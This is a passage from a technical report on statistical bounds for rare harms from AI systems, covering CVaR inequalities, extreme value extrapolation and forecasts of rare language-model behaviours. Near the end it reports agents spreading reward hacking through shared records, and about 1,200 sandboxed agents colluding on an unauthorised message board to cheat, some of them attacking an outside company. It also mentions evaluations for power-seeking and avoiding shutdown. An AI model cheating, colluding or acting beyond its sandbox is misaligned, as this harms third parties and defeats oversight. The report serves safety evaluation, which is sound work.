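A smaller tail fraction separates them but requires a longer test. After 10,000 clean sessions, the zero-failure bound limits the harm rate to about 1 in 3,300. If no loss exceeds $1,000,000, the 99.9% CVaR is at most $1,000,000 × (1/3,300)/0.001, or about $300,000. No valid rule based only on the losses can give a noticeably lower bound, for the same reason that none can bound the average loss much below $300.

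A developer needs about 3/f clean sessions before any valid 95% bound on CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction f of sessions, can fall below the maximum loss. That is about 3,000 sessions for the worst 0.1% and 3 million for the worst one in a million.

### Bounds for losses with a known maximum

The best-known bounds on CVaR are much looser than this. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved an upper bound for losses between 0 and M. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR is at most the test's CVaR plus

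M√(5 ln(3/δ)/(f·n)).

For 10,000 sessions, a tail fraction of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.43M, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss regardless of the test results. The margin falls below M only after about 20,500 sessions. Brown's result also assumes that losses vary continuously. The payment assistant's losses don't, but adding a random fraction of a cent to each one would satisfy the assumption.

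Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, take a different approach. Their method allows for the possibility that the test has missed a share ε of sessions with the worst possible loss, where

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, restate the bound in a form that is easier to interpret. If ε is smaller than f, the bound is

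(ε/f)·M + (1 − ε/f)·(the test's CVaR for the tail fraction f − ε).

If ε is at least f, the assumed worst losses fill the whole tail, and the bound is M. With 10,000 sessions, ε is 1.2%, twelve times the tail fraction f of 0.1%. The bound on the payment assistant's CVaR is therefore $1,000,000, whether the test contains no thefts or ten. The bound can fall below $1,000,000 only after about 1.5 million sessions.

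The next table gives the 95% bounds after 10,000 clean sessions.

| Tail fraction | True CVaR | Brown | Thomas and Learned-Miller | Counting harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $143,000 | $122,000 | $3,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $452,000 | $1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $1,430,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $4,520,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

After a clean test, Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound equals Hoeffding's bound on the average divided by the tail fraction f, capped at the maximum, M. It is tighter than Brown's bound when f is above about 7%. Brown's is tighter for smaller f because its margin grows as 1/√f instead of 1/f. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound was significantly tighter in most of their own experiments, but it is a poor fit for a rare harm with a very small tail fraction.

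*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a tighter inequality for rare harms. It replaces the loss range under the square root with the CVaR itself, which is small when harm is rare. The paper notes that the bound can't be computed directly because the unknown CVaR appears on both sides, but after a clean test, a developer can solve the inequality for the CVaR. With a million clean sessions and a tail fraction of 0.1%, this gives a bound of about $11,600 for the payment assistant, compared with $143,000 from Brown's inequality and $3,000 from counting. With 10,000 sessions, the bound is still above the maximum loss.

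All these bounds depend on M, including Thomas and Learned-Miller's. Their paper originally said that its bound did not, which would have made it attractive for losses with no known maximum. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this. The upper bound requires a largest possible loss but not a smallest one. CVaR is never below the average, so an assumption-free upper bound on CVaR would also be an upper bound on the average, which the Bahadur–Savage theorem rules out.

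### Losses with no known maximum

If losses have no maximum, the developer has to assume something else about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes that large losses become rare at least exponentially fast, which excludes heavy tails. Its bound is also one-sided, and the paper leaves to future work the case that matters for a safety claim, where the estimate falls below the true CVaR.

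*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) covers heavy tails by assuming a limit on a moment of the losses and cutting off extreme values before estimating CVaR. According to *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026), earlier results of this kind also assumed that the distribution has no gaps. The payment assistant's losses violate this assumption because their distribution has a gap between $0 and $1,000,000.

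Mulumudi and colleagues drop that condition. They assume that the average of X^(1 + b) is at most a known number K, for some b between 0 and 1, and give an error limit of

(2/f) · K^(1/(1 + b)) · (ln(2/δ)/n)^(b/(1 + b)).

This depends on n in the same way as the best error limit for the average, but has an extra factor of 1/f, which is 1,000 for the worst 0.1%. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when a developer uses test data to choose the system with the lowest CVaR.

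The formula can't yet be used as a safety bound, because the theorem as printed limits only how far the estimate can lie above the true CVaR, and a safety claim needs a limit on how far it can lie below. A later theorem covers both directions, but it contains a constant whose value the paper doesn't give. Even a margin of the printed size would be wide. If the payment assistant's developer somehow knew the average squared loss, the margin at b = 1 would be about $121,000 for 10,000 sessions, twelve times the true CVaR.

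A heavy tail makes CVaR even harder to estimate than the average. For the Pareto losses with a minimum of $1,000 and a tail index of 1.1, the average over the worst 0.1% is about $5.9 million. A test with 10,000 losses provides only its ten largest to estimate that figure. Losses above $4.3 million, roughly the size of the largest one in such a test, account for about 81% of the true CVaR and 43% of the average loss. A developer could fit a curve to the largest losses and calculate CVaR from it, but that requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

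Comparing systems by their test CVaR can be unreliable too. Mulumudi and colleagues construct two candidates, one with a strictly lower true CVaR, and show that changing a single observation can reverse which one has the lower test CVaR. When the losses have finite moments only up to order 1 + b, the probability that a test is this fragile can shrink as slowly as about n^(−b), apart from a logarithmic factor. A developer who picks the candidate with the lower test CVaR may therefore be relying on one session.

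### Limiting toxicity in language models

Researchers have already used CVaR to filter the answers of language models. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the model unchanged and release only answers whose machine-assigned toxicity score is below a threshold. Their method chooses the threshold in three steps:

1. Generate several answers to each calibration prompt, and collect human toxicity scores for them.
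2. For each possible threshold, record the worst human score among the answers that would pass, or zero if none would.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which the upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these scores stays below the target, and does so at every lower threshold too.

The scores run from 0 to 1, so the loss has a known maximum. The experiment used 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, 60% of them for calibration, and tested tail fractions of 50%, 25% and 10%. A toxicity classifier replaced the human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it produced the machine scores. On the remaining prompts, the method kept CVaR at or below targets between 0.15 and 0.35.

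The version that Chen and colleagues recommend calculates its bound from a normal approximation, so its 95% guarantee holds only in the limit of many prompts. It would fail for rare harms just as the t-test does. At the 99.9% level, only six of the 6,000 calibration prompts fall in the tail. If all six scored zero, the estimated CVaR and its standard error would both be zero, so the bound would be zero too.

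They also tested two versions with finite-sample guarantees, which were more cautious and rejected more answers. One uses the same kind of allowance for missed losses as Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound. With 6,000 prompts, the allowance alone adds about 0.175 to the bound on the average of the worst 10%. For the worst 0.1%, the bound would equal the maximum score of 1 until the developer had about 1.8 million scored prompts.

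Both kinds of guarantee assume that the prompts keep coming from the same population. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by adjusting the threshold after every answer. The method calculates c + (X − c)₊/f, where X is the latest loss and c is a running estimate of the VaR. It makes the filter stricter if the result is above the target and more lenient otherwise, and it also updates c.

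For losses with a known range, the filter provably keeps the CVaR of the losses that occurred over T rounds at or below the target plus a constant divided by √T. This holds for every sequence of losses, even one chosen by an adversary. However, the bound describes losses that have already happened, and the filter learns from a harm only after it occurs.

The experiments tested the method on Llama 3.2-3B, with toxicity scores between 0 and 1 and tail fractions from 25% to 10%. With a tail fraction of 15% and a target of 0.1, the method kept CVaR close to the target even when the experimenters made toxic answers more common over time. A fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples was much stricter than necessary.

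The proven guarantee takes far longer to become informative. With a tail fraction of 15%, the main part of the allowance above the target falls to 0.1 only after about 23,000 rounds. The constant in this allowance grows roughly as 1/(4f²) as the tail fraction f shrinks, so for the worst 0.1%, the allowance would stay above the maximum score of 1 for about 63 billion rounds.

| Method | Loss | Smallest tail fraction tested | Guarantee |
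|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal tail risk control | Toxicity, 0 to 1 | 10% | In the limit for the main version, finite-sample for two looser ones |
| Rockafellar–Uryasev conformal inference | Toxicity, 0 to 1 | 10% | Past losses, in the long run |
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning | Toxicity and positive sentiment, 0 to 1; harmfulness cost with no fixed range | 10% in training, 20% for unseen fractions | None on harm |

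These experiments support claims about tail fractions of 10% or more. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions is 10,000 times rarer than a 10% tail, and one that occurs once in a billion is 100 million times rarer. Liu and colleagues report that researchers have no accepted procedure for choosing the tail fraction, and that studies of energy systems often use values between 1% and 10%.

The targets also allow severe harm. A model can meet a CVaR target of 0.1 over the worst 15% of answers even if 1.5% of all answers cause the maximum loss. To rule out a maximum loss in 1 of every 100,000 answers with the same tail fraction, the developer would have to set the target below 0.00007. Certifying that target would take at least 300,000 clean answers, as many as the zero-failure bound requires.

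## Estimating harms larger than any observed

A developer who doesn't know the largest possible loss can still try to extrapolate. If a test contains many losses of different sizes, how quickly the largest ones become rarer as size increases may indicate how often even larger ones would occur. *Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics, provides the curves for this, and engineers use it to estimate floods higher than any on record. The result is an estimate, not a guarantee, because the unseen losses may not follow the pattern of the observed ones.

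### Three shapes for the largest loss

Suppose the developer divides a long record of sessions into blocks of 1,000 and notes the largest loss in each block. In 1928, the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published a law for such maximums: if their distribution settles into a fixed shape after shifting and rescaling, that shape must be one of three. The central limit theorem is the corresponding law for the average loss in a block.

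A single formula covers all three. In the version given by *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils Following the Catastrophe Modeling Paradigm*, with z standing for the rescaled maximum, it is

P(maximum ≤ z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)).

The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the *shape*. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−z)).

| Shape | Name | Large losses | Example |
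|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | fall off as a power of their size | Pareto |
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | eventually fall off faster than any power | normal, exponential, log-normal |
| ξ < 0 | Weibull | stop at a finite maximum | all amounts from $0 to $1,000,000 equally likely |

A loss is log-normal if its logarithm is normally distributed. When the shape parameter ξ is positive, it equals 1/a, where a is the tail index, so the variance is infinite when ξ is at least 0.5 and the mean is also infinite when ξ is at least 1.

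The theorem doesn't apply to every system. The payment assistant, for example, loses either $0 or $1,000,000, so the largest loss in a block can only be one of those two amounts, and no rescaling gives its distribution any of the three shapes.

### Fitting the losses above a threshold

Keeping one loss per block wastes data, because a bad block may contain several large losses. The developer can instead use every loss above a threshold u. If the losses have one of the three limiting shapes, the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

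P(X > u + y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The shape ξ is the same as before, and the *scale* β sets the typical size of the excess. At ξ = 0 this is the exponential distribution. The developer then proceeds in four steps:

1. Choose the threshold. If it is too low, the data include ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's pattern. If it is too high, too few losses remain.
2. Find the scale and shape that make the observed excesses most probable.
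3. Repeat the fit at higher thresholds. The shape should stay about the same.
4. Extrapolate to rarer losses.

For the last step, let s be the share of sessions with a loss above u. The loss that a smaller share p of sessions exceeds is

x = u + (β/ξ)·((s/p)^ξ − 1).

This comes from multiplying the previous formula by s, setting the result equal to p and solving for the loss.

Suppose a trading agent loses more than $1,000 in 100 of 10,000 test sessions, or 1%. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the excess losses has a scale of $1,000 and a shape of 0.5. For the loss exceeded in one session in a million, s/p is 0.01/0.000001, or 10,000, and its square root is 100. The estimate is therefore $1,000 + ($1,000/0.5) × (100 − 1), or $199,000. A test of 10,000 sessions is unlikely to include a loss this rare.

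With k excesses, the standard error of the shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, which here is 0.15. The 95% range for the shape is therefore about 0.2 to 0.8. The table shows how the estimates vary over this range if the scale stays at $1,000.

| Loss exceeded in | Shape 0.2 | Shape 0.5 | Shape 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | $3,900 | $5,300 | $7,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8,600 | $19,000 | $50,000 |
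| 1 in 100,000 | $16,000 | $62,000 | $314,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $28,000 | $199,000 | $2.0 million |

The three shapes give similar estimates where the test has plenty of data, but their estimates of the one-in-a-million loss differ by a factor of 70. Allowing for error in the scale as well narrows that range slightly, to between $29,000 and $1.4 million, because samples that give too large a shape tend to give too small a scale. The developer would need about 1,000 losses above $1,000, or 100,000 sessions, to estimate the one-in-a-million loss to within a factor of two either way.

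Estimates of how often a loss exceeds a given size are far more uncertain. With a shape of 0.5, the agent loses more than $1 million once in 25 million sessions. With a shape of 0.2, it does so once in 33 trillion sessions, and with a shape of 0.8, once in 430,000.

When the fitted shape ξ is negative, the curve ends at u + β/|ξ|, which is an unreliable estimate of the missing maximum loss. If the same fit had given a shape of −0.2, the curve would end at $6,000, but the 95% range for the shape would put the end anywhere from about $4,000 to $24,000. That range also assumes that the generalized Pareto formula holds up to the largest possible loss. By the corollary of the Bahadur–Savage theorem described earlier, no rule can find a reliable maximum from the data alone.

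### The dispute over epidemics

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb made the best-known attempt to apply these methods to catastrophes. They developed their approach for war deaths in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). Their *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies it to the death tolls of 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The Black Death accounts for nearly 40% of those deaths.

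They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and got a shape of 1.62, which implies an infinite mean. Since no epidemic can kill more people than exist, they made the fit on a transformed scale. A death toll Y becomes

L − H·ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll considered and H is the world population, then 7.7 billion. This barely changes the tolls on record but moves H to infinity, so a curve with no maximum can describe the transformed data. Converting back gives a finite average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

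The shape's standard error is 0.52, so its 95% range is about 0.6 to 2.6, which includes values below 1, where the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could lead to a finite estimate of the mean, but they argue that the variance would still be infinite. They also varied every death toll at random by up to 20%, and the fitted shape stayed above 1 in all 10,000 altered datasets. This is good evidence that errors in old chronicles don't drive the result. However, it doesn't address the uncertainty from having only 25 epidemics, which is about five times as large as the uncertainty from altering the tolls.

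The physicist Álvaro Corral objected in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) that the data can't establish a power law. He fitted a log-normal distribution to all 72 epidemics and found that it described them well. He then simulated 72 epidemics from this distribution, which has a finite mean, and drew the same diagnostic plots that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence for an infinite mean. His plots looked almost the same as theirs. The power law described the data about as well as the log-normal only among the 21 largest epidemics.

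Corral also found that the shape failed the stability check. The fitted power law has a shape of 2.9 at a threshold of about 33,000 deaths, and it keeps falling as the threshold rises. A log-normal distribution would produce this drift. In a second paper, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), Corral again concluded that a power law is possible but unproven.

The objection is convincing about the infinite mean, but it gives little reassurance about the risk. With Corral's fitted values, the log-normal has an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, or about 14 million if no toll can exceed the world population. Both curves therefore put the true average well above the recorded average of 4.9 million, and the choice between them matters most for epidemics larger than any in the list.

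Knowledge of how epidemics grow can support a choice of tail when the data don't settle it. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a heavy one. If the total growth g follows an exponential distribution, e^g follows a Pareto distribution. Someone who extrapolates losses from an AI system would need a comparable reason to think that large losses grow out of small ones.

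### Forecasting the riskiest query

Extreme value methods need numbers that vary, but a test in which a model refuses every harmful request appears to provide none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful response. This probability varies even among queries that the model refuses almost every time. One such query may have a one-in-a-million chance and another a one-in-10,000 chance. They used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

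They first convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and has no maximum, so extending a line of scores can never produce a probability above 1. They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the left side to ln(1/n) gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

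ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The February 2025 version of the paper prints this formula with −b instead of +b, which contradicts the previous line of the derivation. A developer who copies the printed formula will get badly wrong answers.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. Between these points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. On a straight line of scores, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries:

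| Queries | −ln p | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 99.4%.

The researchers assume a Gumbel tail, which fixes the shape of the scores at zero and removes the uncertainty that dominated the trading example. But ten scores can hardly confirm that choice, since the standard error of a shape near zero would be about 0.3. If the shape were 0.3 from the one-in-1,000 point onward, with the same slope there, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 20% instead of 1.7%. With a shape of −0.3, it would be about 0.3%. The researchers justify the Gumbel tail partly by analogy with how language models' errors shrink as training grows, so the case for it depends mainly on how accurate the forecasts were.

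### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments concerned instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and producing or handling 9 biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training generated 100,000 queries. The researchers tested four Anthropic models, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which saves computation because it takes a single run of the model.

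A second set of experiments gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. These experiments replaced the queries with 100,000 system prompts that assigned the model jobs such as sales or medicine. In both settings, the researchers compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten.

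| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

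The tail method is clearly better than the bell curve, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for dangerous substances fell within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% when the method extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The method's very small error for misaligned choices rose to 0.19 on questions for which no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve.

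For a safety claim, underestimates matter most. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time for dangerous substances and 24% of the time for misaligned choices. A 95% upper confidence bound must be too low in at most 5% of tests, so the forecasts alone can't serve as one.

One experiment came closer to measuring actual harm. The researchers sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query, or 500 when too few queries showed any harm, and counted how many contained a key ingredient or step. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted the change 75% of the time. These results are encouraging for deployments of up to 10,000 queries.

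Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The forecast uses only ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test, and even the highest of those scores may not belong to the extreme tail. The paper gives no uncertainty range for a forecast. Its deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than its tests, and far smaller than the billions of queries that popular models receive. Real attackers also adapt, but the test and deployment queries came from the same source.

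### A test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on 85,601 real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. They used 44 prompts at a time to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For each of 11 models, the median forecast was too low for at least one deployment size. The shortfall at each model's worst deployment size ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no steady trend from small models to large ones.

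This test was harder than the original because it used 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test by Jones and colleagues, and because the figures are for each model's worst deployment size. An offensive first word is also a poor proxy for serious harm. Still, this test is better evidence than the original of how the method performs on prompts that people wrote.

The forecasts can be too high or too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 conversations to forecast the extremes among 50,000, their forecasts of answer length and machine-rated toxicity were too high on average, possibly because those scores have a ceiling. They also show that a line fitted to ten points tends to give forecasts that are too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. This may explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates in about a third of cases instead of half. A developer therefore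 can't correct the forecasts by multiplying them all by a fixed safety factor.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, and train the model to reduce the gap between forecast and outcome. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. The first attempts with toxic prompts ruined the models, which then replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept nearly all ordinary replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error shrank by a little less than half. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk.

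### Forecasts that stop at the worst observed query

Angell and colleagues, whose importance-sampling estimates of elicitation probability came up earlier, use those estimates for a simpler forecast. Let F(τ) be the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. If deployment brings n independent queries from the same population, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

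For example, if one of 1,000 test queries exceeds τ, the forecast for 1,000 new queries is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. But if no test query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, even for a billion new queries. The paper refers to extreme value theory, but this formula doesn't fit a model to the tail, so it gives zero probability to anything worse than the worst test query.

In an experiment with 7,725 queries, the researchers used 30% of the queries to predict the outcomes for the rest, and the forecasts matched well. The queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, split at random, so almost certainly every request had rewordings in both groups. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but not for new kinds of request.

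This work estimates the probability of any answer that a judge considers harmful, not just one chosen sentence. Combining such estimates with a fitted tail would remove one weakness of Jones and colleagues' experiments, though the result would still depend on the choice of tail.

### Extremes with a different cause

All of these extrapolations assume that the largest harms come from the same mechanism as the smaller ones. Suppose the trading agent also has an isolated software fault that loses $10 million once in 100,000 sessions on average. The fault doesn't occur in 90.5% of 10,000-session tests. In those tests, the fit has the same shape as before and is just as stable at higher thresholds. It estimates the one-in-a-million loss at $199,000, but the true figure is $10 million. The fault also adds $100 a session to the average loss, while the losses in the fitted tail add $30.

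Schwarzer and Niekum built the same situation into their password game. Most prompts followed familiar templates for tricking the model, but 0.32% contained text that a computer had optimized to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually included at least one. They argue that no forecasting method can make up for a test that contains only common prompts when the scores of those prompts reveal little about the scores of rare ones.

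The simplest way for a developer to check an extrapolation is to read the records of the largest losses and ask what caused them. If most come from bad trades and two come from a currency-conversion error, the two groups need separate fits, and two losses are too few to fit. The developer can also fit the tail to a tenth of the sessions and check it against the rest, as Jones and colleagues did with queries. Failing this check is a good reason to reject the extrapolation, but passing it supports the forecast only up to the size of the full data set, because a fault too rare to appear there can't affect the result.

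The strongest support for extrapolating from observed harms to larger ones comes from the design of the system. If every loss comes from the same trading routine and differs only in the size of the trade and the movement of the market, large losses plausibly continue the pattern of small ones. But an AI assistant that can write code, send messages and move money can cause harm in many separate ways, and its mild failures may be unrelated to its worst ones.

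### Zeros, graded severity and near misses

After a clean test, there is no excess over any threshold, so every scale and shape fits the data equally well. A single theft doesn't help much, and even ten thefts of $1,000,000 each would show how often thefts happen but not how their sizes vary. Elicitation probabilities estimated by repeated sampling have the same problem. A query with no harmful answers in 100 samples gets an estimate of zero, which makes ψ minus infinity. Jones and colleagues took more samples when fewer than ten queries had an estimate above zero, and they couldn't use the bell-curve method in that experiment because there were too many zeros.

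A graded measure of severity can supply the missing variation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* scores answers by their length or repetitiveness, so a moderately long answer counts as a step towards a runaway one that wastes computing power. These scores set the levels for multilevel splitting, which estimated the probability of extreme answers with as few as 200 evaluations. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, so the probabilities are meant for comparing models under fixed conditions, not as rates in real use.

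*Near misses* can do the same for harms that a safeguard stops. When a second check blocks the payment assistant from sending money to an unverified account, the developer might record the amount. If the blocked amounts range from $1,000 to $60,000, the developer can fit a tail to them and estimate how often the assistant would attempt a transfer of $1,000,000. To turn that estimate into a harm rate, the developer also needs to know how often the second check fails, and whether it fails more often for large transfers.

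Such a record is useful only if a near miss is an earlier stage of the harm. A rude answer is less severe than instructions for a weapon, but it isn't a step towards them, so a curve fitted to both would be meaningless. Blocked payments to fraudsters also can't be used to estimate the risk from a fault that makes the assistant misread an account number, if that fault either sends the whole sum to a stranger or does nothing.

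## Whether the test represents deployment

Every bound so far assumes that the test sessions are independent draws from the conditions of real use, and that the tester recognises each harm that occurs. Real tests meet neither assumption exactly. A developer can often account for this by increasing the bound by some factor, but the size of that factor has to come from outside the test.

### Sessions that influence one another

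Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test sessions in 200 groups of 50, and the sessions in a group share a workspace or a base prompt. Let c be the correlation between two sessions of the same group in whether they cause harm. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always turn out alike. For groups of m sessions, the variance of the measured harm rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)c.

With m = 50 and c = 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the 10,000 sessions provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. The zero-failure bound on the harm rate therefore rises from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 570.

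The formula describes the precision of an average, so it only approximates how much evidence a clean test (one that finds no harms) provides. For rare harms, it gives roughly the least evidence a clean test could provide at a given correlation. If a group with any harms usually contains five or six, a clean test provides as much evidence as about 1,700 independent sessions. If most harms occur singly but a whole group of 50 occasionally fails together, the correlation can be the same, but a clean test provides as much evidence as about 9,000 independent sessions.

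A clean test can't reveal the correlation, because all 10,000 results are identical. A developer who can't justify an estimate of it can count groups instead of sessions. If the 200 groups are independent and all clean, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of groups contain a harm, and therefore that the harm rate per session is at most 1.5%.

AI agents that see one another's work can be much more strongly linked than this. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that they could pass only by breaking a rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record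 cheated too.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a developer ran 12 such networks and saw no cheating, the test would have only 12 independent parts, so cheating could still occur in up to 22% of networks. Treating the 3,072 agents as independent would wrongly give a bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the share of agents that cheat.

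Testing each agent alone would make the results independent, but it would measure only the 7%, not the 94%. The effect also varies widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures show that strong dependence can occur but don't measure how common it is.

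Running agents in separate computing environments doesn't guarantee that their behaviour is independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found about an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company. One agent had posted the first message, and more than 50 others joined within hours. Because the agents influenced one another, their behaviour is closer to one observation than to 1,200 when calculating a confidence bound.

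### Different conditions in deployment

Suppose that no dangerous input is more than r times as common in deployment as in the test. Write p(x) for the probability of input x in the test, p′(x) for its probability in deployment, and h(x) for the chance that it leads to harm. Then

Σ p′(x)·h(x) ≤ r · Σ p(x)·h(x),

so the harm rate in deployment is at most r times the rate in the test, and the bound grows by the same factor. If the share of sessions with a fraudulent invoice could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, r is at least 10. The bound after 10,000 clean sessions then goes from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 330.

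The factor r has to cover every dangerous input, including kinds the developer doesn't know about. It is hardest to limit when people are looking for weaknesses. A wording might turn up in one test session in a million, but in one real session in 1,000 after somebody publishes it as a trick that works. With r = 1,000, the bound after 10,000 clean sessions is 30%.

When a test leaves out some inputs entirely, no finite r exists. If the omitted inputs make up 0.1% of real use, the test is consistent with harm in every one of them. The bound is then about

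0.1% + 3/n,

which is 1 in 770 after 10,000 clean sessions and still almost 1 in 1,000 after a million. No harm rate below 0.1% follows from the test without a further assumption about the missing inputs. For the payment assistant, with its $1,000,000 maximum, the omission alone adds $1,000 to the bound on the average loss per session.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a general form of this allowance. If no set of inputs differs in probability by more than τ between the test and deployment, the harm rates differ by at most τ. This bound is useful for harms that occur in several percent of sessions. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to know the mix of real inputs to within 0.001%.

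An average over the wrong conditions can also look reassuring when harms did occur. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached outside organisations' live systems. If the runs are treated as independent, three harms give an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 per run. But Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfigured environment that gave test systems internet access. If, for example, only a tenth of the runs had such access, the bound for those runs would be about 1 in 1,800, which would be the relevant figure for an agent that is always online.

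The developer can also cause the change by patching the system. A patch normally resets the count of clean sessions to zero, but records of the old system may still provide part of the evidence needed to judge the new one. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent with a monitor that scores every action for risk. The developer wants to add a gate that, when the score is too high, either ends the episode or refuses the action and lets the agent try again. A computer replays each logged episode up to the point where the new gate would have acted differently.

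If that point never comes, the logged result is still valid. If the gate would have ended the episode, the result depends on whether the harm came before or after the stop. If the agent would have continued after a refusal, the log doesn't record what it would have done next, so the developer has to restore the saved state and run the rest of the episode.

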